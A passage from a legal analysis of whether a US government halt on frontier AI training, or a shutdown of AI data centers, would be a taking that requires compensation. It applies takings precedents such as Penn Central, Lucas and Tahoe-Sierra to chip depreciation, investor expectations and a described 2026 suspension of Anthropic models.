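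These factors point in different directions for AI. The harm the government fears is about as serious as harm can be, and a halt covering every developer would leave no similar owners free to continue. But AI also has great social value, and a company might propose outside testing or better security as a cheaper way to avoid the harm. Location hardly matters because the government would argue that frontier training is unsafe anywhere, whereas a brickyard is harmless in the right place.

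Training a model also does not injure anyone by itself. The injury would come later, when someone misused the finished model or it acted in ways its developer did not intend. A company would argue that the government should ban those later acts rather than training. The government could answer that people can steal or copy weights once they exist, and that separating plutonium at Barnwell would not have hurt anyone by itself either.

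Courts sometimes stop an activity before it causes harm. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), a company ran a hazardous waste landfill, with state permits, above an abandoned coal mine in Illinois. Experts disagreed about whether the ground would sink and release the chemicals. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close the site and dig up the waste because it thought substantial injury was highly probable. Justice Howard Ryan agreed with the result but proposed a test that would require a lower probability of harm when the harm was more severe.

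Much could depend on which test a court used. Suppose the government's witnesses put the chance of a catastrophe from the next generation of models at 5%. That isn't highly probable, so the government would lose under the majority's test. Under Ryan's test, a 5% chance of a disaster that killed a million people might be more than enough. The company would dispute the 5% figure, because no catastrophe of this kind has ever happened, so the estimate would come from expert judgment instead of a record of past accidents.

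Even a court that took such a risk seriously might not close the business at once. In *Reserve Mining Co. v. EPA* (1975), a company was dumping mine waste containing asbestos-like fibers into Lake Superior, which supplied several towns with drinking water. The Eighth Circuit could not say how likely the fibers were to cause cancer. It ordered the company to stop dumping, but gave it reasonable time to find another disposal method.

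The government would cite developers' own statements against them. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The companies could reply that they were calling for caution and did not say that their own training runs were unlawful. On the evidence so far, a judge would probably hesitate to call frontier training a nuisance under existing law, though one serious, well-documented accident could change that quickly.

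### Whether Congress can settle the question

The government would prefer that the judge not weigh this evidence afresh, so Congress could hold hearings and declare in a halt statute that frontier training endangers the public. In *Mugler* the U.S. Supreme Court held that legislatures have the primary responsibility for deciding what public safety requires, but said courts should still look at the substance of a law and reject one that has no real connection to safety. Courts are particularly reluctant to second-guess predictions about national security. In January 2025 the Supreme Court deferred to such predictions when it upheld the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned, though that was a free speech case.

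Defenders of property rights would answer that if findings of danger were enough to ban a use without payment, legislatures could nullify the Takings Clause, because Congress can find a danger in almost anything. The owners with the most to lose would depend on the good faith of the body that wanted to avoid paying them. Holmes likewise warned in *Mahon* that the public would keep extending its power "until at last private property disappears." The argument is older than *Mahon*. *State of Kansas v. Walruff*, published by Oxford University Press, recounts that a year before *Mugler*, federal judge David Brewer ruled that Kansas could not outlaw a previously legal brewery without compensating its owner.

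This reply is convincing against a bare declaration, and *Lucas* adopts it for land that has lost all its value. It is less convincing as a reason to ignore findings altogether, because a judge can read the testimony and test results behind a finding and decide whether they support it. Legislatures also often ban dangerous products without paying, and those bans have not eliminated private property.

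Owners have a better argument that does not require them to deny the danger. Since *Lingle*, courts have treated whether a law is justified as a separate question from who should bear its cost. Proof that frontier training is dangerous would justify Congress in stopping it, but would not necessarily show that the companies should absorb the whole loss, especially if their conduct was lawful when they invested and officials had encouraged it. The government's best response is that Scalia kept the nuisance exception even for total losses, so some dangers justify both banning a use and refusing to compensate its owner. To use that exception, the government would have to prove in court that frontier training poses such a danger.

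## The balancing test for partial losses

If a halt leaves a company in possession of property that still has some value, neither fixed rule applies, and the company has to win under *Penn Central*. Courts would decide every claim over a training ban and most claims over a shutdown this way. No particular drop in value guarantees a win, and owners usually lose.

### The tower above Grand Central

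New York City passed a landmarks law in 1965 and designated Grand Central Terminal a landmark two years later, over the objection of its owner, the Penn Central railroad company. Penn Central then needed a city commission's approval to change the outside of the building. In 1968 it leased the space above the terminal to a developer for $1 million a year during construction and at least $3 million a year afterward. The architect Marcel Breuer drew up one plan for a 55-story office tower on top of the terminal and another that also involved tearing down part of the facade. The commission called the first plan "an aesthetic joke" and rejected both.

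The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the city, six to three, in 1978. Justice William Brennan admitted that the Court had never found a set formula for these cases, but he named three factors that mattered most:

- **Economic impact:** how much the regulation costs the owner.
- **Expectations:** how far it interferes with "distinct investment-backed expectations."
- **Character:** what kind of action the government took. A physical invasion looks more like a taking than a public program that spreads benefits and burdens across the economy.

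Penn Central's claim was weak on all three factors. The company could keep using the terminal as a station with shops and offices, as it had for 65 years, and it did not dispute that this could earn a reasonable return. Brennan thought that use was the company's main expectation for the site. The city had not physically invaded the property, and its law covered more than 400 landmarks under a general plan. The city might also have approved a smaller building, and Penn Central could transfer its unused building rights to some of its nearby lots. Brennan thought those rights might not have been full compensation if there had been a taking, but they did reduce the loss.

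An AI company under a training ban would be in a slightly better position than Penn Central, because it would lose an existing use of its property rather than be denied a new one. Otherwise the cases are similar, since a data center campus that can still run inference is a lot like a terminal that can still serve trains.

Owners have done badly under the test since then. *An Empirical Study of Implicit Takings* (2016), by the law professors James Krier and Stewart Sterk, examined more than 2,000 reported takings decisions from 1979 to 2012. It found that claims over regulation almost always failed, while claims over other kinds of government action did considerably better. Many of those cases were local land-use disputes, and a company with a switched-off data center would have a stronger claim than most of the owners who lost, but its odds would still be poor.

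### How much an owner has to lose

Most of the useful figures come from the Federal Circuit. In *Cienega Gardens*, which involved apartment owners who could not leave a low-income housing program, the court found that the owners could earn about 0.3% a year on their equity, compared with 8.5% on a similarly safe investment. It treated the difference as a 96% loss and found a taking.

The court replaced that method in a 2007 decision about other owners in the same program. It said that trial judges should measure the loss against the value of the whole property, not one year's return, and should count any benefits that the new laws gave the owners. In *CCA Associates v. United States* (2011), the loss measured that way was 18%, and the court found no taking. It said it knew of no case in which a court had found a taking when the property lost less than half its value.

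*Rose Acre Farms v. United States* shows how much the outcome can depend on how a court measures the loss. In 1990 the government traced salmonella outbreaks to three of the company's egg farms in Indiana. It restricted sales of fresh eggs from infected henhouses for about two years, so the company had to sell many eggs at lower prices for pasteurizing. The trial court found that profits had fallen by 219% and awarded more than $5 million. The Federal Circuit reversed in 2009. The eggs had lost only 10.6% of their value, and the court thought the profit figure was misleading for a business with thin margins.

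An AI company could produce an equally dramatic figure. Suppose the hypothetical campus takes in $3 billion a year and costs $2.8 billion to run. If a training ban cut its revenue by 10%, a $200 million profit would become a $100 million loss. The company could call that a 150% fall in profit, but after *Rose Acre* a court would probably focus more on the value of the property.

| Case | Property | Loss | Taking? |
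|---|---|---|---|
| *Rose Acre* (2009) | Eggs | 10.6% of value | No |
| *CCA Associates* (2011) | Apartment building | 18% of value | No |
| *Walcek* (2001) | Wetlands in Delaware | About 60% of value | No |
| *Florida Rock* (1999) | Wetlands bought for mining | 73% of value | Yes |
| *Cienega Gardens* (2003) | Apartment buildings | 96% of annual return | Yes |

If chips moved from training to inference lose half their value, a training ban costs the owner 12% of the value of the whole campus, 20% of the value of all the chips, or 50% of the value of the training chips. The 12% and 20% figures are close to the losses that failed in *Rose Acre* and *CCA Associates*. A 50% loss might be enough for the Federal Circuit to begin to take a claim seriously, but only if the court ignored the rest of the chips, even though the company could switch its chips between training and inference whenever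 it liked.

A glut of inference computing could raise the loss to 30% of the campus's value. That would still be too little to support a takings claim, and the government would argue that part of the loss should not count. If prices fell because other developers had moved their chips to inference, part of the loss came from restrictions on those developers' property.

A shutdown, by contrast, would eliminate 85% of the campus's value on the figures used earlier, more than the loss in *Florida Rock*. A joint venture that owns only the land, buildings and power equipment would lose 62.5%, close to the loss in *Walcek*, where the claim failed. A leasing company that owns only the chips would lose everything, so it would have the strongest argument on this factor, even if a court refused to apply the *Lucas* rule to movable goods.

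### What an investor could expect

The expectations factor can decide a case on its own. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court thought this factor weighed so strongly against the company for most of the data that the other two did not need to be considered. The Court said that a reasonable expectation had to be more than a "unilateral expectation or an abstract need," and that a company in an industry with a long history of public concern and regulation should expect more regulation.

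The Federal Circuit went further in *Chang v. United States* (1988). In 1986 President Reagan imposed sanctions that stopped Americans from working in Libya, and several petroleum engineers lost their contracts with a Libyan oil company. The court denied them compensation because relations between the two countries were widely known to be bad when the engineers signed, and anyone who does business abroad takes the risk that the government will respond to events.

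In later cases, including *Appolo Fuels v. United States* (2004), about a coal company barred from surface mining near Cumberland Gap, the Federal Circuit asked three questions:

1. Was the owner in a highly regulated industry?
2. Did the owner know about the problem behind the regulation when it bought the property?
3. Could the owner have anticipated the regulation, given the rules at the time?

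AI developers could answer no to the first question, at least for anything they bought before the middle of 2026. The government had restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022, and for a little over a year it made developers report their largest training runs, but it had never required them to get permission to train a model.

They would have much more trouble with the second question, because they had been describing the problem in public for years. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, urged the Senate to create an agency that would license the most powerful models and could revoke the licenses. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* recounts that in September 2023 Anthropic, then worth about $4 billion, published a safety policy that required it to pause training temporarily if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle.

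The evidence grew in 2026. Buntz (2026) reported in *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* that Anthropic had raised $65 billion and then said in June that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. That month, Anthropic (2026) also proposed a policy framework under which developers would answer to a government agency with the authority to act on their safety tests. By September, senators were negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

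The government would probably rely most on the prospectus that Anthropic made public on October 26, 2026, for its share offering. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and says that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic accident. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company also warns of "disproportionate regulatory action" over its views on safety. A government lawyer would argue that investors who had read these warnings could not have been surprised by a halt.

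The company would answer that a prospectus is supposed to list everything that could go wrong. Anthropic's has about 94 pages of risks, and if every disclosed risk defeated a takings claim, almost no public company could bring one. That is a good answer for the routine warnings, but it is less convincing for the warning about catastrophe, because Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, found no modern precedent for a warning that goes that far. On the other hand, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the filing plays down the danger and tries to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. He reads the company's business plan as depending on AI that improves AI, so an investor who took that plan at face value would have expected more training.

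### Amodei's call for a power to block training

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for AI legislation. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that the outline would let the government block the internal training of a frontier model, as well as its release, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, calls this close to a license to train. Amodei had called for a power to block dangerous systems as early as June (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block 'dangerous'*).

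This would hurt Anthropic in a case over a blocked training run. The company could hardly say that it never expected the government to use a power its own chief executive had asked for, at least for chips it bought after he asked.

It would help the government much less in a case over a general halt. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable." He wants an agency to judge one model at a time, under a defined process. Parekh notes that Amodei prefers limits on what models can do to limits on computing, which would directly reduce demand for chips. An investor who studied the proposal would have expected some training runs to be delayed or refused, but would have had little reason to expect idle data centers.

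A court might also hesitate to hold the essay against anyone. The test depends on what a reasonable investor would expect, and one executive's opinion about what the law should be does not settle what a data center owner in Ohio expected it to become. And if companies lost their claims by warning about their products, their lawyers would tell them to stop giving warnings. Porcaro (2026) is less sympathetic in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* He thinks AI companies have put so much effort into warning the public that they may have only themselves to blame if the government believes them.

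### What the government encouraged

The companies' best evidence comes from the government. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14318 to speed up permits for data centers. The order covered large facilities for AI training as well as inference. It also told the Commerce Department to start an initiative offering qualifying projects financial support, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives.

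In its policy recommendations on data centers, the AI Now Institute, a research group that opposes this support, also points to a tax law signed the same month that lets companies deduct the full cost of data center equipment at once, and to a $1 billion federal loan to restart a nuclear plant that will power Microsoft's data centers. The administration also tried to stop states from regulating AI. A company could reasonably say that in 2025 the federal government was urging it to build as fast as possible.

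Encouragement is weaker than a promise, though, as the owners of the Barnwell nuclear plant learned in *Allied-General*. Executive Order 14318 contains the usual clause stating that it creates no enforceable rights against the United States. The apartment owners in *Cienega Gardens* had more than encouragement, because their mortgage documents, written on a government form, allowed them to pay off the loan after 20 years. AI companies have no comparable document allowing them to keep training.

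Still, encouragement helps to answer the third question from *Appolo Fuels*. Even without a promise, a company can argue that a ban was hard to predict because the only government likely to impose one was paying for part of the construction.

*Cienega Gardens* also supports the companies' argument that expecting regulation is different from expecting a ban. The owners of federally supported housing knew that it was heavily regulated and that the rules could change. The Federal Circuit held that they could still reasonably expect to keep the right to leave the program, because that right was central to their decision to invest. Similarly, the tobacco companies in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* successfully argued that they could expect their ingredient lists to stay secret, even though their industry was heavily regulated. By the same reasoning, an AI developer might have expected testing, reporting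 and licensing without expecting to lose the use of its chips.

### Two clusters, four years apart

These arguments apply more strongly to some parts of a campus than to others, because the owner's expectations depend on when it invested in each part. Concurring in *Palazzolo*, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that the rules in force when someone buys property help determine what that person can reasonably expect, but do not automatically defeat a claim. The Federal Circuit has generally followed her approach.

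| When the company invested | What it could have known | Federal rules on training |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Researchers had warned of extreme risks, but few politicians discussed a halt | None |
| 2023–2024 | An open letter had called for a six-month pause, and Altman had asked for licensing | Reporting of the largest runs, from October 2023 |
| 2025 | The government had dropped the reporting rule and was promoting data centers | None |
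| Late 2026 | Senators had drafted a power to block models, and the government had already forced Anthropic to withdraw two | No statute, but an unpublished framework for checking new models |

People who invested in late 2026 have the weakest case. After the government forced Anthropic to take its newest models offline in June, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) quoted David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst who thought that anyone investing in AI companies should have seen government intervention coming. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) described the government's new arrangements as a de facto licensing system. But the government still had not published its framework, so companies could argue that nobody can form expectations around rules they can't read. According to Parekh, OpenAI also disclosed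 on November 30 that it had paused training its most capable models in September. That made pauses look more normal, although this one was voluntary.

The companies' expectations are strongest for the chips that are worth the least, which hurts their claims. Suppose one company spent $1 billion on chips in 2022 and another spent $1 billion in November 2026. The 2022 buyer had almost no reason to expect a ban, but its chips might now be worth $150 million, and it could not claim much more than that. The 2026 buyer's chips are worth nearly what it paid, but it bought them after a year of warnings.

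Most of the investment falls between these two cases. In 2025 and 2026, when no statute required a license to train, companies bought most of the AI chips now in use. A court could therefore reach different results for different parts of one campus, such as a building finished in 2024, chips installed in 2025 and more chips installed last month. Buildings keep their value much longer than chips, so an owner with an older building could have both a reasonable expectation and a large loss.

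Long contracts make the dates harder to determine. Mills reports that Anthropic's prospectus includes $750 billion in computing commitments, and that some of the company's agreements require minimum payments whether or not it needs the computing. If a company signed in 2025 for chips that arrive in 2027, a court would probably look at the date when the company could no longer back out. That would protect companies that were already bound when the politics changed, but not one that signed another contract the week after Amodei's essay.

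### General rules and singled-out companies

The third factor, the character of the government's action, partly repeats the question of whether the government has taken physical possession. A training ban and a shutdown order both leave the owner in possession, which favors the government. Courts then look at how the burden is shared and why the government imposed it.

*Connolly v. Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation* (1986) is the government's best case on burden sharing. Employers had joined pension plans under agreements that limited them to fixed contributions. In 1980, Congress required any employer leaving an underfunded plan to pay its share of the shortfall. The Supreme Court unanimously found no taking, because the government had not kept any of the employers' property for itself, each employer's bill depended on its own part in the plan, and Congress had regulated pensions for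 years. The employers' contracts did not protect them, because private parties cannot use a contract to escape Congress's power.

AI companies would respond by citing *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998). Eastern stopped mining coal directly in 1965 and had left the coal business by 1987. A 1992 law still made it pay for the health care of about 1,000 retired miners and their families, at a total cost of perhaps $50 million to $100 million. Four justices thought this was a taking. They objected that the law put a severe burden on a small group of companies, reached far into the past, and bore little relation to anything the companies had done.

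The case is less useful than it looks. Justice Kennedy supplied the fifth vote for Eastern, but he relied on due process. He and the four dissenters thought that a duty to pay money was not a taking because it did not affect any particular property. That objection would not apply to a halt, which would affect particular property. But a halt would apply only to future conduct, and Eastern's main complaint was that it was being held liable for past conduct.

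The plurality's concern about small groups would help the companies more. Only a few developers can afford a frontier training run, so a ban limited to such runs would fall on very few owners. Justice William Rehnquist raised a similar objection in his *Penn Central* dissent, noting that New York had picked about 400 landmarks from more than a million buildings. The majority rejected this argument because the city had applied general standards.

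A halt statute with a computing threshold would also apply a general standard. It would reach only a few companies because only a few do what it prohibits, just as a rule about nuclear plants reaches only their owners. A statute would be much easier to attack if it named three developers and left their competitors alone, or if it exempted a developer with connections to the White House.

A general rule also benefits the companies it restricts, and courts have often been more willing to deny compensation when each owner benefits from the limits on the others. Frontier developers say they would benefit. Amodei argues that one company's defection would be enough to put the public at risk, and Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will not slow down much unless the whole industry does. The government could say that a halt guarantees each developer that its rivals have stopped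 too. The argument is weaker against a leasing company or a landlord, which never competed to develop frontier AI and gets only the safety that everyone else gets.

The government's reasons also matter. In *Rose Acre*, the Federal Circuit gave real weight to the government's goal of protecting people from salmonella, even though most of the restricted eggs must have been harmless. In *Cienega Gardens*, the court thought Congress had made a few owners pay for a housing program that taxpayers should have funded. The apartment owners had not caused the shortage of cheap housing, while Rose Acre's eggs were the suspected source of the disease.

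A training ban is closer to *Rose Acre*, because it stops the activity that the government thinks is dangerous. A full shutdown is harder to classify because it also stops inference. If the government stopped inference only because it could not distinguish it from training remotely, part of the owner's loss would result from a gap in the government's monitoring, and the shutdown would start to resemble the housing program.

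### What the TikTok ban adds

TikTok argued in 2024 that the law banning it unless it was sold took its property without compensation. The D.C. Circuit rejected the claim that the company would lose everything, since it still had assets to sell. The Supreme Court later decided only the free speech issue. Neither court explained how national security fits into the *Penn Central* test.

One proposal that came out of the dispute would put it under expectations. It starts from two older lines of cases. In one, which includes *Mugler*, courts let governments ban harmful goods and activities without paying. In the other, which runs from a Civil War currency case through the wartime gold mines to *Chang* and *Allied-General*, they were reluctant to make the government pay for decisions about defense and foreign affairs. Under the proposal, neither would be a complete defense any longer. A court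 would consider both when it asked what the owner could expect, in two steps:

1. Has the government pursued this kind of goal before?
2. Were the particular means it chose within what this kind of business could expect?

TikTok loses on both factors. The government has always protected national security, often by banning imports, and a ban on a foreign-owned app is roughly an import ban. If the factors are evenly balanced, the proposal would let expectations outweigh even a total loss. Its defenders argue that otherwise the government would have to compensate drug dealers whenever it banned a new drug.

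The proposal is attractive because it turns an all-or-nothing defense into one consideration among several. A judge could weigh the danger of frontier training without having to call it a nuisance. The proposal also explains many lower-court results, including those in the cases about gambling machines and bump stocks.

This test works less well for an AI halt. The first step is too easy to satisfy, because the government can say that almost any law serves safety or national security. The second step depends heavily on TikTok being foreign. Congress has broad power over foreign commerce and has used it to ban imports since the country's early years, but limits on domestic computing have no such history. The nearest precedent is the gold mine order, which was issued during World War II. An American AI company could therefore have a fairly good claim under this test, even though it was designed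 to defeat TikTok's.

Under the proposal, courts would not require close historical parallels for a new industry, since it will not have any. But if the lack of past bans never helps the owner, the second step has little effect, and owners in every new industry would have weak expectations simply because the industry is new. It seems better to count the lack of past bans modestly in the owner's favor, and to give it less weight as public debate about a ban becomes more specific.

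A court might also count the danger twice. After *Rose Acre*, it already considers public safety when it weighs the character of the government action. If it also gave the owner's expectations less weight because the activity was dangerous, one argument would decide two of the three factors. Chief Justice Roberts objected to the same kind of double counting in *Murr*.

The cases do not fully support letting an owner's expectations defeat a claim for a total loss. The proposal relies on *Allard* and *Allied-General* as examples of total or nearly total losses, but no court had found the property worthless in either case.

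The proposal would make the government name the specific threat and explain how its rule addresses it, so that officials could not use national security as a pretext. That requirement would be useful in an AI case. A court would have to apply it carefully after *Lingle*, which removed from takings cases the question of whether a law is effective. But whether the stated threat is the real one is a narrower inquiry, and it bears on whether an owner could have foreseen the rule.

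### A training ban and a full shutdown

A claim over a training ban would very probably fail. The loss is 12% of the campus or 20% of the chips, and the Federal Circuit has never found a taking for a loss that small, which would usually be enough to defeat the claim. The company would have a respectable argument that the ban upset its investment expectations, especially for chips it bought in 2025. But the character of the government's action would favor the government, because a general rule against the dangerous activity leaves the owner with a working business. The result could change for an unusual owner whose property is useful only for training. A small developer with no inference customers might be close to that position, though it could probably rent its chips to a company that has such customers.

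A permanent shutdown is a much closer case. The owner of the whole campus loses 85%, more than the owner lost in *Florida Rock*, where the takings claim succeeded. If it built the campus in 2024 or 2025, it can argue that no law required a license, that the federal government was encouraging construction, and that even the loudest critics within the industry were asking for something milder. The government would cite *Central Eureka*, the gold mine case, and any evidence of danger it had.

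The outcome for that owner probably depends on why the government stopped inference. If the government could show that any large cluster might be used for secret training, and that no cheaper monitoring would work, the shutdown would look like a safety rule and the owner would more likely lose. If inspectors or slower network cables would have been enough, a court could easily decide that the company was bearing the loss for the government's convenience. A leasing company that lost the whole value of chips it bought in 2025 would have a somewhat better claim than the campus owner. A company that bought its chips in December 2026 would have a worse one, and might lose even if the chips lost all their value.

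All of this assumes the shutdown is permanent. Most proposals for a halt would let the government lift it once AI could be made safe, and an owner who may get its data center back in two years has a different claim.

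## Temporary halts and half-built data centers

If a halt is a taking, the government still has to pay for it after lifting it. The U.S. Supreme Court set that rule in *First English Evangelical Lutheran Church of Glendale v. County of Los Angeles* (1987). In 1978 a flood destroyed the buildings at the church's canyon campground. In January 1979 the county banned construction in the flood zone, and about a month later the church sued for the loss of all use of its land. The California courts refused to consider compensation. Under state precedent, an owner first had to get a regulation struck down and could then claim compensation only for any period after that when the government kept enforcing it.

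The Supreme Court reversed. Chief Justice Rehnquist wrote that once a regulation has taken all use of a property, "no subsequent action by the government" can remove the duty to pay for the time it lasted. He relied on Second World War cases in which the government paid for temporary use of a warehouse and a laundry. The government, not the owner, decides whether to withdraw the regulation and pay for the time it was in force, or keep it and pay for the property. With chips, the difference between these options would shrink each year, because chips returned after four years would be worth little.

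In *First English*, the Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that the church's land had been taken. It left open whether the county could defend the ban as a safety measure, and it did not address normal delays in getting permits. The California courts then found no taking. An AI company would likewise have to prove that a temporary halt was a taking before it could rely on *First English*.

### Thirty-two months at Lake Tahoe

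The main obstacle is the Supreme Court's *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). Runoff from new roofs and driveways was feeding algae that clouded Lake Tahoe. From August 1981 to April 1984, a regional agency banned nearly all building on the most sensitive land while it wrote a development plan. The owners who sued included about 400 people with vacant lots, most of whom wanted to build a retirement or vacation home eventually.

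The landowners argued that the 32 months were a separate piece of property, which the agency had taken completely, so the *Lucas* rule on total losses applied. The Court disagreed, six to three. Justice Stevens wrote that if courts divided property that way, every delay in issuing a permit would count as a total ban. He also reasoned that a temporary ban cannot make land worthless, because the land "will recover value as soon as the prohibition is lifted." He worried that officials who had to pay for every pause would rush their planning or skip it.

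The owners had given up any argument under the *Penn Central* balancing test, and the trial judge thought they would have lost under it anyway. Buyers around the lake held their lots for an average of 25 years before building, and 32 months is about 11% of that.

Stevens left some room for later claims. He called the length of a restriction an important factor and accepted that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism." He did not set a maximum length, and Dumas called that choice wise in *Supreme Court Reaffirms the Importance of Land-Use Planning*.

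Rehnquist dissented. He compared the ban to a lease, because the government would have had to pay if it had rented the lots for those years and left them empty. He also noted that the supposedly permanent ban in *Lucas* had lasted less than two years, while the Tahoe owners, counting a later injunction, had been unable to build for almost six. All six justices in the majority have since left the Court, and Justice Thomas, who dissented, is still on it. A future Court might therefore be more open to Rehnquist's view, although John Roberts, now the chief justice, argued and won the case for the planning agency.

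### How much of a chip's life a halt uses up

Stevens's reasoning depends on the property keeping its future value, but chips lose value quickly. Newer chips do the same work faster and with less electricity, so an old chip eventually isn't worth running. Large cloud companies have generally assumed in their accounts that servers last five or six years. The table uses a five-year life for a chip and shows how much of it a shutdown as long as the Tahoe moratoria would use up.

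| Property | Useful life left when the halt begins | Share used up in 32 months |
|---|---|---|
| New chip | 60 months | 53% |
| One-year-old chip | 48 months | 67% |
| Two-year-old chip | 36 months | 89% |
| Three-year-old chip | 24 months | 100% |
| Building with 30 years left | 360 months | 9% |

These percentages probably understate the loss in value, because a chip earns the most when it is new. If its earnings fall by a third each year, the first 32 months bring in about 75% of its lifetime earnings.

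The building is in much the same position as a lot at Lake Tahoe, but the three-year-old chip will never earn anything again. Stevens distinguished a permanent loss of use from a restriction that only temporarily lowers a property's value, and a halt that outlasts a chip is permanent from the owner's point of view. A tenant whose lease expired during the halt could similarly argue that it had lost its entire interest in the property, because Stevens wrote that courts must consider how long an owner's interest lasts as well as how much land it covers.

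The government could answer that under a training ban, the owner can run inference on the chip from the first day, so no time is lost. Even under a shutdown, the owner may be able to sell the chip to someone who can use it, perhaps in another country, unless export controls or a treaty prevent the sale. The government could also argue that idle chips barely wear out. They lose value because better ones replace them, and a worldwide halt might slow that loss if it reduced demand for new designs. That seems less likely if chip makers keep improving their products for inference.

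The government's most important answer is that courts don't need a new fixed rule, because they can already weigh lost time under the balancing test. A court would probably agree, especially since *Lucas* may not cover movable goods at all. But the chip owner would have a better case under the balancing test than the Tahoe lot owners did. It could show from its own accounts what each idle month cost, while the Tahoe owners had offered no specific evidence of harm.

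Two Federal Circuit decisions suggest how much the type of property could matter. In *Bass Enterprises v. United States* (2004), the government delayed drilling on oil leases for 45 months while it studied whether drilling near an underground nuclear waste site was safe. The court found no taking. The oil stayed in the ground, just as the gold had in *Central Eureka*. In *Yancey v. United States* (1990), a federal quarantine for bird flu stopped a Virginia family from selling hatching eggs from a healthy turkey flock. Breeding turkeys are productive for only a short time and cost money to feed, so the family sold them for slaughter and lost about 77% of the flock's value. The court found a taking, even though the quarantine was temporary and protected public health.

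Chips are more like the turkeys than the oil. The government could answer that the Yanceys' birds were not sick, whereas the chips idled in a shutdown could be used to train a dangerous model. That argument is less persuasive for chips that the owner was using only for inference.

A 32-month shutdown of the hypothetical $10 billion campus would reduce the value of its $6 billion of new chips by $3.2 billion to $4.5 billion, or 32% to 45% of the value of the whole campus. Idle buildings and power equipment would add to the loss. The total would be far below the 85% loss from a permanent shutdown but close to 50%, and the Federal Circuit knew of no successful claim for a loss below 50%. A leasing company that owned only the chips would lose 53% to 75% of their value, or about 90% if they were two years old. A halt of two or three years could therefore leave the campus owner with a weak claim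 and the chip owner with a fairly strong one.

### A pause with no end date

If a halt were to last until AI could be made safe, a company would argue that the halt is permanent because nobody knows how to make AI safe, and that the cases on temporary bans therefore don't apply.

The Tahoe moratoria didn't have a firm end date either. The first was to last until the agency adopted its plan. But the agency had legal deadlines for that work, and the trial judge found that it had worked in good faith even though it missed them. A court considering a halt would probably look for similar evidence that somebody was working to end it, such as a funded research program, written criteria for lifting the halt, or regular reviews by an agency with the power to lift it. If the statute simply banned training, a court would have good reason to treat it as permanent, like the *Lucas* law, which was "unconditional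 and permanent" at the time of trial. If such a ban was a taking and Congress later repealed it, *First English* would still require payment for the years it had been in force.

Congress might also pass a six-month pause and keep renewing it. The Tahoe owners complained of "rolling moratoria," but the Supreme Court had not agreed to review that theory, so it didn't consider it. A court would probably add the pauses together, at least if Congress had renewed them without reassessing the danger, because counting only the latest six months would make the limit on temporary bans meaningless.

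The lack of an end date would also make it hard for a company to decide when to sue. The Tahoe owners argued that the moratoria were takings from the moment the agency adopted them, so they could not rely on what later happened to any particular lot. A chip owner that sued in the first month of a halt would have to predict how long the halt would last. One that waited three years could prove its loss exactly, but it would have to survive that long without the income, which owners who borrowed to buy their chips might not be able to do.

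A company also could not claim compensation for losses caused by the political debate before a halt. In *First English*, the Court repeated that changes in a property's value while a government is deciding what to do are ordinary risks of ownership. If chip prices fell by 20% because Congress was considering a shutdown, and the shutdown never passed, owners would almost certainly get no compensation.

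### The June 2026 suspension

The federal government came closest to imposing a halt on June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, and that the company cut off all its customers to be sure of complying. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

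The order was not public. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), its most likely legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department tell a company by private letter that it needs a license for a particular activity. The department has regularly used such letters to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Anthropic said the government was worried about ways of getting around the models' safety controls. The company considered these workarounds minor and common to other developers' models.

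Anthropic would probably have lost a takings claim. Under the order, it kept the weights and all its computers, and it could still train models and sell its older ones. The controls lasted 18 days, which is about 10% of a model's commercial life if a better one replaces it after six months. The Federal Circuit's decision in *Chang*, the Libya sanctions case, would also make it hard to claim compensation for restrictions on dealing with foreigners.

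Anthropic's best argument under the balancing test would have been that the government singled it out. Just Security found no clear reason why the order covered only Anthropic's models, and noted speculation that the administration was targeting the company, which the Department of War had labeled a supply chain risk in February.

The government could also have argued that Anthropic chose to cut off its American customers, since the order applied only to foreigners. Anthropic could have answered that it had no way to check the citizenship of all its users overnight. Anthropic's argument seems better, because an order causes a shutdown if the company can obey it only by shutting down completely. The American customers would have had little hope of compensation because, like Omnia, they lost the benefit of a contract through an order to their supplier.

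It is not clear whether Anthropic or any customer has sought compensation for the suspension. Suits against the United States for money must be filed within six years, so they have until June 2032. If Anthropic thought the department had exceeded its powers, it would more likely have asked a court to cancel the order than sought compensation, but the government withdrew the order before a court was likely to have ruled.

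### Permits and half-finished buildings

*Tahoe-Sierra* fits undeveloped land much better than it fits chips. If Congress banned new data centers for three years, an empty site would still be there afterward, and its owner would probably have no claim. An owner who had poured the foundations would be in a stronger position because of a state-law doctrine called vested rights. In its usual form, the doctrine lets builders finish under the old rules if they had a valid permit and spent substantially in reliance on it before the rules changed.

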